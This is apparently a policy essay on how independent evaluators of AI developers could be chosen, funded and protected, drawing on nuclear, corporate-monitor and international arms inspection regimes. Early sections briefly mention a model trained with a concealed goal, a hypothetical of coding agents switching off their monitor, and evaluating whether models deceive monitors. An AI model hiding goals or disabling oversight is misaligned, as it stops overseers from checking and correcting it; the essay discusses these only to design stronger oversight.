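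Rating inspectors is harder, because somebody has to measure how good they are. If developers did the rating, inspectors would again have a reason to please them. A better method is to hide a known problem in a model and see which inspectors find it. Anthropic researchers tried something like this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth team failed, but it could only query the model and had no access to its internals or training data. A rating body would therefore have to give every candidate the same access, so that differences in access didn't affect the ratings.

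The United States came close to assigning inspectors in finance after the 2008 crisis. Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and the agencies had given top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to each new structured security. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never set up the board. Nobody therefore knows how well the board would have worked, but its history shows that a scandal doesn't always lead quickly to an assignment scheme.

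A randomly chosen evaluator still needs to be paid. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who would pay evaluators and how they could sustain a business. Under pooled funding, every developer would pay a levy into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its computing power, and the fund would pay evaluators fixed fees. The levy would have to be compulsory, because evaluators might soften their reports if a developer could leave the fund after a harsh one. Taxpayers could pay instead, but inspections would then compete with other public spending.

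For now, most of the nonprofits rely on donations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that this doesn't make them independent. He traces a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this to oil investors paying for environmental inspectors.

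The comparison is partly fair. A donor with shares in Anthropic would lose money if a report sank the company. But many of these donors fund evaluators because they fear AI, and an evaluator who wants to please them might exaggerate a danger. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that money changed any finding, and he says his point is about structure and public trust. He is right about that, because a reader who doesn't already trust the donors has little reason to trust the evaluators they pay. METR's policy contains a good test, which is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every conflict in full. But METR applies the test itself, which weakens it as a safeguard.

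### Other business, old jobs and new ones

The letter's ban on "other significant commercial business" would exclude firms like Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic. But large consultancies are among the few organisations that could assign hundreds of people to inspections within a year.

Evaluators have tried to write these rules down in a standard called AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum offers as an example of good terms. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in it. One question in the standard is whether any evaluator "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, so an evaluator who left the developer last month or expects to join it next month can truthfully answer no.

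Bak-Coleman gives real cases. In one, a member of the group that assessed Anthropic's research speed-up for METR in November was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, and METR disclosed the talks on its own disclosures page, which is Bak-Coleman's evidence. But the checklist wouldn't have required a less scrupulous evaluator to mention them. Disclosure may also be too weak a remedy for this conflict, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired has a personal reason to avoid offending the company. The METR assessor could have handed the work to a colleague instead.

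AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. It rules out financial control by the developer under evaluation, but requires only disclosure of a competitor's stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. There is no public sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges. Still, OpenAI has a reason to want a rule against control by competitors, since a rival could use an evaluator to embarrass the company or learn its methods.

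A cooling-off period requires a gap between an inspection and any job with the inspected company. It can cover jobs the inspector held before the inspection or jobs she takes afterwards. OpenAI has included cooling-off periods in its protocols for the November pilots.

Strict rules about past ties would exclude much of the expertise in such a young field. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. ChatGPT had just come out 48 months before December 2026. If evaluators had to exclude everyone who had worked for a frontier developer since then, they would lose many of the people who know how such companies train and monitor their models. *PNAS* only requires disclosure, and a rule like that would keep far more of them. American heart specialists have a useful compromise for their treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant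 tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Likewise, a former OpenAI engineer could explain OpenAI's systems to an evaluation team without writing the team's conclusions.

A rule against joining a developer for a year or two after inspecting it excludes nobody from inspection work. However, some inspectors would refuse to give up a well-paid job for that long. California's law on non-compete agreements also makes such a rule difficult to impose by contract. A statute that barred developers from hiring their recent inspectors would be more secure.

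### Publication, redactions and staff

When a company has to approve a report, it can delay publication by not replying. A default of publication prevents this by letting the evaluator publish on a fixed date unless the company has shown why a passage must be delayed or removed. The main drawback is that a company with a short deadline may overlook a secret, and will probably ask for more redactions than it needs as a precaution.

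In Transluce's pilot, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board makes the final decision on which requests are justified. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company, only two of the foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is one of the two, which makes him a better judge of requests than a manager would be, though he is still not an outsider.

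A retired judge with a technical adviser could rule on redactions more independently. She would read each disputed passage with and without the redaction, hear both sides privately and decide within, say, two weeks. But another person would see the secrets, and someone would have to pay her. She might also misjudge which detail of a training method would help a rival.

Publication rules don't help if employees are too frightened to talk to the evaluator. After OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni said that former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed his description. The open letter's signatories ask for candid one-to-one conversations between evaluators and staff, but the letter's retaliation clause protects only the evaluators.

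California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The list doesn't include outside evaluators, so an employee who reports the same danger to METR can't count on this protection. A legislature could add accredited evaluators to the list. Companies would then lose some control over their secrets, and a few employees might use the protection in an ordinary quarrel with a manager. The legislature could limit both problems by protecting only what employees tell a named evaluator about safety.

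Evaluators need protection from lawsuits too. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a safe harbour, under which a developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its rules of engagement. An honest developer gives up almost nothing by making this promise. The same paper calls evaluators under contract "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for researchers without such a contract. By that definition, none of OpenAI's four assessors is a third party.

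### The right to disclose limits

Apollo Research uses the term "meta-transparency" for openness about the conditions of an inspection: what the evaluator asked for, received and had to leave out. For its pilot, Transluce has promised to publish every request for further access, whether OpenAI approved it, and how the answer affected Transluce's conclusions.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a company's coding agents ever switch off their monitor. The agents carried out 40,000 tasks in October. The company gives her 10,000 transcripts that it selected, and she finds no case of an agent switching off the monitor. She asks for the other 30,000 and the company refuses.

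If she may report only her result, the public reads that she found no case in 10,000 transcripts. That sounds reassuring, and it would be if she had drawn them at random. Let *D* be the number of bad transcripts among the 40,000. A random quarter would miss each of them with a probability of about ¾, and would miss all of them with a probability of about

(¾)^*D*

For *D* = 11 this is about 4%. So after a clean random sample, a reader could be fairly confident that the whole month had no more than ten bad transcripts.

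But the company chose the sample, so the calculation no longer applies. The other 30,000 transcripts could contain any number of bad ones. If the evaluator is allowed to disclose that the company chose the sample and refused her request, the reader knows not to draw the reassuring conclusion, even though she has learned nothing new about the agents.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the company. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom showed that sceptical buyers assume the worst when a seller could prove a product's quality but keeps quiet. Sellers with good news then speak up, which makes the others' silence look even worse. By the same logic, a developer with clean transcripts should want to release all 30,000. But it may have an innocent reason to refuse, such as customers' privacy, and readers can't easily tell whether that is the real reason. The pressure also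 fades if readers get used to seeing a similar list of refusals in every report.

An evaluator can't disclose limits she doesn't know about. If the company keeps a second set of logs and nobody tells her, she won't ask for it or report that it is missing. The right to disclose limits also can't make up for a ban on publishing results, such as the one on internal-only models in Transluce's pilot. Transluce could tell readers about the ban, but they wouldn't know whether the unpublished results were good or bad.

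### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Bak-Coleman points out that embedded evaluation borrows from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps resident inspectors, usually at least two, at every operating nuclear power plant in the country. The NRC's rule on inspections, 10 CFR 50.70, is short and specific.

The plant's owner must let NRC inspectors examine records, premises and activities related to the licence. It must also give them a rent-free office with full access to the plant and enough privacy that nobody can see or overhear them at work. Inspectors get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and followed the ordinary security and radiation rules. Employees may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

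Other rules protect the inspectors' independence. The NRC employs them, and although it charges the plant for their time, the plant can't raise or withhold their salaries. They and their spouses may not own shares in companies on a list of those the NRC regulates. An inspector generally has to leave a site after seven years, which is long enough to learn a complicated plant but is meant to be too short to start identifying with its staff. Federal rules also forbid plant owners from punishing workers for giving the NRC information about suspected violations.

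The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes its inspection reports by default. A company that wants a document withheld as commercially sensitive has to explain why in a sworn statement, and the NRC, not the company, decides. Nuclear companies have operated under these rules for decades.

Much of this would transfer to an AI developer. METR's position at Anthropic is already similar, except that it depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a nuclear plant that shut out its inspectors would risk its licence. Unannounced inspection would have to work differently. An inspector walking through a reactor building may see a leaking pipe or a sleeping guard, but she would learn little by walking past programmers. At an AI company, she would instead need to search logs and code without the responsible team finding out.

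Nuclear inspectors also have detailed technical rules to check a plant against. An AI inspector often has only the company's own safety framework, so she has to rely more on judgment about whether a practice is dangerous. This makes it easier for the company to dispute her report.

### Corporate monitors

The US Justice Department uses a different system for companies accused of crimes. Prosecutors sometimes agree not to pursue a case if the company reforms, and they may require it to hire a monitor, often a former prosecutor, to check on the reforms for two or three years.

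Under the rules of the department's Criminal Division, the company proposes three candidates and may say which it prefers. Prosecutors interview them, a committee reviews the choice, and senior officials must approve it. If none of the three is suitable, the department can ask for more names. The company pays the monitor and must promise not to employ or have other ties with the monitor for at least three years after the work ends.

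When the company lists candidates for monitor and the government picks one, both have a say in the choice. The company can keep its harshest critics off the list, but it can't be sure of getting its favourite. It can also leave out anyone who would be a real security risk, without having to prove anything. A monitor can be more demanding than an invited evaluator, because a company that obstructs a monitor may break its agreement and face prosecution.

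But the public usually learns little about what monitors find. The bank HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 after admitting failures to stop money laundering. A judge ordered the release of a redacted version of one of the monitor's reports, but a federal appeals court reversed the order in 2017 and the report stayed secret. Monitors also depend on the government's continued interest. In 2025 the Justice Department restricted their use and ended some monitorships early, including those at the mining company Glencore.

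An AI developer could agree to a monitor in a settlement. If California and OpenAI settle their lawsuit, they could let OpenAI propose three evaluators and the attorney general choose one. The agreement should also require a public report, because OpenAI's critics have little reason to trust a secret one.

### Levels of assurance

Independence rules determine whether a reader can believe an evaluator, but not how much evidence the evaluator has. A scale proposed in January 2026 addresses the evidence problem by grading audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. An audit at the lowest level examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest level, auditors continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

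On this scale, a six-week pilot like Transluce's is close to the bottom, though this is not a criticism of Transluce. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic has some features of the upper levels, but METR depends heavily on records that Anthropic's systems produce. To resist deception, an auditor needs evidence from other sources. The auditor might compare the company's list of training runs with electricity use at its data centres, or with bills from its cloud provider. If the bills suggest a large run that is not on the list, the discrepancy would need an explanation.

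The levels would help readers who can't judge an audit's methods. A politician who hears that a company has "passed an independent audit" could ask which level it was. But a company could misuse the levels by choosing a strict one for its safest product and advertising the result as though it covered the whole company.

### Scarcity, security and capture

The most immediate objection to strict rules is that there aren't enough evaluators. Suppose eight organisations can test whether a model deceives its monitors. Three do business with developers, two depend on donors who own shares in developers, and one has just hired someone from the company under inspection. An assigning body that excluded all six would have only two left to inspect all the frontier developers in the country.

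A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, and argues that a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would create a separate profession by guaranteeing demand for outside verification. That is plausible over several years. Until then, it would be sensible to be strict about the people who write the conclusions and more lenient towards those who supply technical help, as the heart specialists are. Negotiating for a job, being paid for results, or being controlled by a developer or its rival should disqualify an inspector even now, because few organisations need any of these to do the work.

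Developers may object that assignment would force them to admit strangers to some of their most sensitive systems. Reactor owners have the same worry, and 10 CFR 50.70 requires even federal inspectors to follow the plant's security procedures. The assigning body could do the background checks itself and hear a developer's objections to a particular inspector. Transluce's terms already limit OpenAI's screening to security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If developers had to justify a rejection in writing on one of those grounds, and the rejection could be appealed, they could still exclude a likely spy but would find it harder to exclude a critic.

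A public assigning body may also become too close to the industry. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had independent resident inspectors at the plant throughout, but they couldn't make up for lenient managers at the agency. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner financial loss had largely driven that decision.

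Staff can also take an agency's confidential information to the companies it oversees. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the US body that inspects auditors, and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors would examine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges that included this conduct. An AI company that knew which evaluator and which model the body had drawn could likewise prepare for the inspection, so the body's employees need cooling-off periods too.

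Political favouritism could make an inspection too harsh rather than too lenient. An official could send the most hostile evaluator on the list to a company he dislikes and spare its competitor. Amodei wants safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions in any law that lets the government block a model. Assigning evaluators by public random draw would take that choice away from the official, but he could still influence who gets onto the list. The body should therefore publish its criteria and ratings, and let rejected evaluators appeal to a court.

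## How do sovereign states consent to inspection?

A state normally admits international inspectors because its government joined a treaty, often decades before anyone planned the visit. No world legislature can impose inspection on a country the way US law imposes it on an American nuclear plant, which must admit the NRC's inspectors as a condition of operating.

Most experience with inspecting sovereign states comes from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the past year, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. Most of these visits pass without a public dispute.

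### Consent through treaties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the main rules on how states consent to treaties. A state can consent by signing a treaty, by ratifying it (formally confirming the signature, often after a vote in parliament), or by another method the parties have chosen. A treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't joined it. Long-standing, widespread practice among states can also create rules that bind states that signed nothing, but no such rule requires a state to admit weapons inspectors.

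The IAEA inspects under safeguards agreements, which are treaties between a state and an international organisation. Governments drafted a separate convention for such treaties, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), whose preamble refers to "the consensual nature of treaties". Too few states have ratified it for it to take effect, but it largely repeats the rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention, which covers treaties between states.

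Consent obtained by unlawful force is invalid. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (reproduced by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that advises on international law), a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Article 51 invalidates a signature obtained by threatening the negotiator. Some developing countries wanted the convention to cover economic pressure too, but the drafting conference adopted only a declaration condemning it. A government that accepts inspectors to escape sanctions has therefore given valid consent.

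How a state can withdraw depends on the treaty. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but it doesn't need their approval. After leaving, it remains responsible for violations it committed as a member.

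While a state belongs to an inspection treaty, it can't decide again before each visit whether to consent. An international court considered a similar issue in 1923, after Germany had stopped the steamship *Wimbledon* from carrying munitions through the Kiel Canal. Germany had agreed in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open, but argued that it couldn't have given up its right to stay neutral in a foreign war. The court held that the right to make binding commitments is part of sovereignty. By the same reasoning, Iran has already consented to the inspections provided for in its safeguards agreement, which took effect in 1974.

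A state that has given general consent to inspection still controls its airports, its roads and access to buildings. Its consent gives IAEA inspectors a legal right to enter, but each visit also needs the state's practical cooperation, and the IAEA has no police force to compel it.

### Routine nuclear inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires its members without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for these agreements. The state agrees to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities and to keep accounts of that material. Inspectors compare the accounts with the operators' records, measure the material themselves, and use seals and cameras to detect whether it is moved between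 visits.

The model agreement limits this consent. On a routine inspection, inspectors may go only to "strategic points" agreed beforehand and see only specified records. They must normally give at least 24 hours' notice for plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, though they may make some routine inspections unannounced. State officials may accompany inspectors if this doesn't delay or impede them.

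There is even a maximum amount of routine inspection. For a reactor it is a sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days. For a plant handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the yearly maximum in inspector-days is

30 × √*E*

where *E* is the amount of material in "effective kilograms", a unit that weights material by its usefulness for a bomb. The maximum is never below 450 days. Because of the square root, a large plant with four times as much material as another gets only twice as much inspection.

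A state may also take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine. It must tell the IAEA how much material is involved, but the IAEA has no right to approve the project or learn its secrets.

Inspectors who stayed within these limits could miss a great deal, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme there that the IAEA's annual visits to declared facilities had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly, where they checked the material Iraq declared in the places Iraq had agreed to show them.

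### Special inspections and North Korea

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may ask for a special inspection if the state's information and explanations, together with the results of routine inspections, are not enough for the agency to do its job. Inspectors can then ask to see records or places that routine inspections don't cover.

But the state has to agree again. Under the model, the two sides must consult at once, and the IAEA "may obtain access in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration or to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member governments. In an urgent case, the Board can call on the state to act before the dispute is settled.

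If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone into weapons, and report the matter to the Security Council. The Board can make this finding without proving that the state is building a bomb, and the state can't challenge it in arbitration. Refusing inspectors may therefore let a state hide what it is doing, but the state can't stop the Board from drawing attention to the refusal.

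North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Samples that inspectors took at its Yongbyon nuclear centre suggested that it had separated plutonium on several occasions, so it might have much more. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that appeared to store waste from the process. Such waste keeps a chemical record of the work that produced it, so samples from the sites could have shown whether the declaration was true.

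In February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme and that the IAEA was relying on American intelligence. The Board declared access essential and urgent and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, and the Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

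North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The two governments postponed full inspection of the North's past nuclear activities until much of the reactor project was complete, a point it never reached. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

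The IAEA followed its procedure almost exactly but did not get into either site. North Korea's refusal also gave it something to bargain with, although the freeze it later agreed to kept the reactor shut for eight years, which a special inspection alone could not have done. The only special inspection usually counted as a success took place in Romania in 1992, at the request of a new government that wanted to expose what the old dictatorship had done.

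### Short notice and managed access

After the discoveries in Iraq, governments negotiated a supplement to safeguards agreements, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). It is another treaty, so a state must consent to it separately. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016, then stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's instructions.

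*Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), the version that most EU members signed, also requires a state to describe every building on its nuclear sites and declare related research even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors may visit any place on a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They are no longer limited to strategic points, so an official can't turn them away from an unexplained building next to the reactor.

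Inspectors may also take environmental samples, such as dust from a wall that could contain traces of uranium, at places the state never declared. If the state can't provide access to such a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring location or by some other means. The IAEA has to give its reasons in writing and let the state explain an inconsistency before drawing conclusions. It must normally give the state that chance before asking for access, but it can ask for access first if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

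Under Article 7 of the model protocol, a state can ask for managed access on these visits to stop the spread of knowledge useful for weapons, to meet safety and security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The restrictions must still let the IAEA do what is needed to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared activities.

Suppose inspectors want to check whether a factory hall contains secret centrifuges for enriching uranium. The factory makes turbines by a process its competitors would like to copy. The state could have the operator cover the control panels and ban cameras while inspectors walk through the hall and wipe surfaces for uranium particles. It could not refuse them entry and offer only a written assurance from the factory's director.

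The five states that the NPT recognises as having nuclear weapons accept inspections on easier terms, because the treaty doesn't require them to prove they have none. NTI (2021), a nonprofit working on nuclear risks, explains that the United States has kept the right to decide when and where managed access applies and has excluded activities of direct national security significance from inspection. A state that can shield a room and also decide whether shielding is justified has consented to much less than one that has to satisfy the inspector.

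### When a state may reject an inspector

The IAEA employs its inspectors, but it can't send one to a state that hasn't accepted her. Under INFCIRC/153, the director general proposes her in writing, giving her name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to answer. If it accepts her, the director general may designate her to carry out inspections there.

A state may object to an inspector when the IAEA proposes her or at any time afterwards, without giving a reason. The IAEA must then propose somebody else. A state can thus exclude a suspected spy without proving anything, but it can also exclude an inspector for being too effective.

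If a state's "repeated refusal" to accept inspectors would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". The model agreement doesn't specify how many refusals count as repeated or what action is appropriate. The Board can't designate a rejected inspector over the state's objection. It can press the state to change its mind or, if the shortage of inspectors leaves the IAEA unable to verify the state's material, make the same adverse finding as after a refused special inspection.

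Under the Additional Protocol, a state accepts an inspector if it doesn't reject her within three months, so it can't keep her out by not replying. The state must also give inspectors visas valid for repeated visits, but it can still object to an inspector later.

Iran used that right in September 2023, when it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Grossi said they made up about a third of the most experienced core group working there and included enrichment specialists. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed the withdrawal but condemned it as disproportionate. Iran presented it as a response to criticism from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and had not shown that the inspectors had done anything wrong.

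Iran excluded experienced inspectors whom the IAEA could not quickly replace, but it still accepted many others, so it could claim that inspections were continuing. An inspector new to an enrichment plant may not notice recent changes to the piping. Iran lost little from the exclusions for over a year. The harm to inspections was hard to measure, and the IAEA's Board did not pass a resolution calling on Iran to reverse its decision until June 2024. That November, Iran agreed to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors.

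The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a better rule on when a state can object to inspectors. A state can reject people on the list of inspectors in advance, and a later objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state has notice of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone from the inspection team.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets one member demand an inspection of any site, declared or not, on another member's territory or under its control. The accused state has no right to refuse, because by joining the convention it consented in advance to inspections requested by any other member, including a hostile one.

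The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague would carry out the inspection as follows:

1. The accusing state sends the OPCW's director general a request that identifies the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection.
3. The director general informs the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
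4. The accused state may propose a different perimeter around the site within 24 hours of their arrival. It must take them to the perimeter within 36 hours, and the two sides may negotiate for up to 72 hours more. If they don't agree, the accused state's perimeter applies, though it should include the whole area that the accuser requested.
5. The accused state must let the inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
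6. The inspectors have up to 84 hours at the site, unless the accused state agrees to extend the inspection.

The vote is designed to make an inspection hard to block. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, explains that three-quarters of all Council members must vote to stop it, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That means 31 of the 41, so states that abstain or miss the meeting help the inspection proceed. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the Council had to approve each inspection instead, a state with a dozen allies might be able to avoid inspection.

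The accused state may have five days between receiving notice and letting inspectors into the site, which is long enough to remove equipment and wash floors. A late inspection could still be useful, because the inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time and some chemicals leave traces that are difficult to wash away.

Inside the perimeter, the state may use managed access. It can put away papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, or limit the analysis of samples to chemicals relevant to the convention. It may have the inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. It may also take account of its constitution's rules on property and searches, which would let the United States respect the Fourth Amendment. But if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way, and may not use managed access to hide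 a violation.

No state appears to have used this procedure, although governments have often accused one another of violating the convention. A state that requested an inspection might have to reveal how it knew about the site. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state would claim that they had cleared it, even if it had spent the five days cleaning the site. It could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's defence laboratories. Some officials and analysts warned early on that the procedure would stop deterring violations if nobody used it. Its disuse could mean either that it has deterred violations or that governments no longer expect anyone to use it.

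*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States, Britain and France should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing three Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. It also questions the choice of one of the targets. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the three sites, a research centre at Barzah, in November 2017 and had reported no sign of banned activity. A new inspection could have tested the allies' claims about the sites. But Syria might not have cooperated, since an OPCW team that it had invited to investigate the Douma attack waited about a week before reaching the town.

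### Iraq and the Security Council

The UN Security Council can also order inspections that a state would not have chosen. By joining the United Nations, a state agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, which can include binding measures to deal with a threat to peace. These inspections also rest on consent, but the state gives it only once, when it joins, and it covers almost anything the Council might later require. The UN Charter contains no procedure for leaving.

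In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. A special commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear one. Iraq accepted the terms within days, while sanctions were severely damaging its economy and foreign troops held part of its south. It could not claim under Article 52 that its consent had been coerced, because the Council had authorised the coalition's use of force. In August the Council demanded unconditional access to any place, record or vehicle the inspectors wanted to see.

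Iraq resisted inspection anyway. In September 1991 its soldiers held inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days, trying to recover documents about its nuclear programme. Iraq then gave way and let the inspectors leave with the papers. In July 1992 it kept UNSCOM out of the agriculture ministry for about three weeks. It then admitted a team with no members from the countries that had fought it. The team found nothing, but by then nobody could know what the building had contained when UNSCOM first arrived.

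In 1997 Iraq expelled the American inspectors, and UNSCOM withdrew almost everyone else in protest. Iraq let the inspectors return a week later, after Russia intervened. The following year Iraq won special rules for eight presidential sites, where diplomats had to accompany the inspectors. Iraq thus gained some say over who inspected it, although the Security Council had not given it that right.

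Some of Iraq's suspicions were justified. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Many of UNSCOM's inspectors were on loan from governments, which made such abuse easier. When the Council set up a new commission later that year, it made the inspectors UN employees. A state may object to an inspector's nationality because it is trying to hide weapons, or because it correctly suspects that she works for her own government.

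UNSCOM still achieved a great deal. Its inspectors supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and exposed a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied for years. They had support that the IAEA usually lacks, including foreign intelligence, their own aircraft, sanctions that the Council would not lift until Iraq had disarmed, and the threat of military force. UNSCOM left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for failing to cooperate, and inspectors did not return for nearly four years.

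In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the broadest rights yet. They could enter presidential sites on the same terms as any other site, interview Iraqis privately or abroad, and choose their own teams. Iraq admitted them while American troops gathered in the region. By March 2003 the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but they wanted several more months to continue their work. The United States and Britain invaded that month, and their own search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

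### Iran since June 2025

Iran and the IAEA disagree about whether the consent Iran gave in 1974 still holds after an attack. The chronology comes from an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work and withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

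On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. Grossi has the better legal argument, because a state can't use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. Iran never ratified the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains this rule, but the rule also binds states as customary law. Iran also remained a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its safeguards agreement lasts as long as it is a party.

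War can still make an inspection impossible or dangerous. Under INFCIRC/153, if a state decides that unusual circumstances require longer limits on access, it and the IAEA must promptly arrange for inspectors to do their job within those limits. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures that could have served this purpose. The procedures covered inspections and reports for all declared sites, including the bombed ones.

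By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to Grossi's speech to the Board (IAEA, 2025). But Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement itself (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). On 20 November, the Board passed a resolution demanding details of Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day.

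A second war, which began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes, stopped all field inspections. Mehr News Agency's *گروسی* (2026) reports that inspectors returned in June, but only to the power plant at Bushehr. Iran still cooperates there, helping to arrange the equipment inspectors need to check used fuel before it is stored. It has not accepted repeated requests to see a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the IAEA has never inspected. Iran had agreed to a visit there in 2025, but that year's attacks prevented it.

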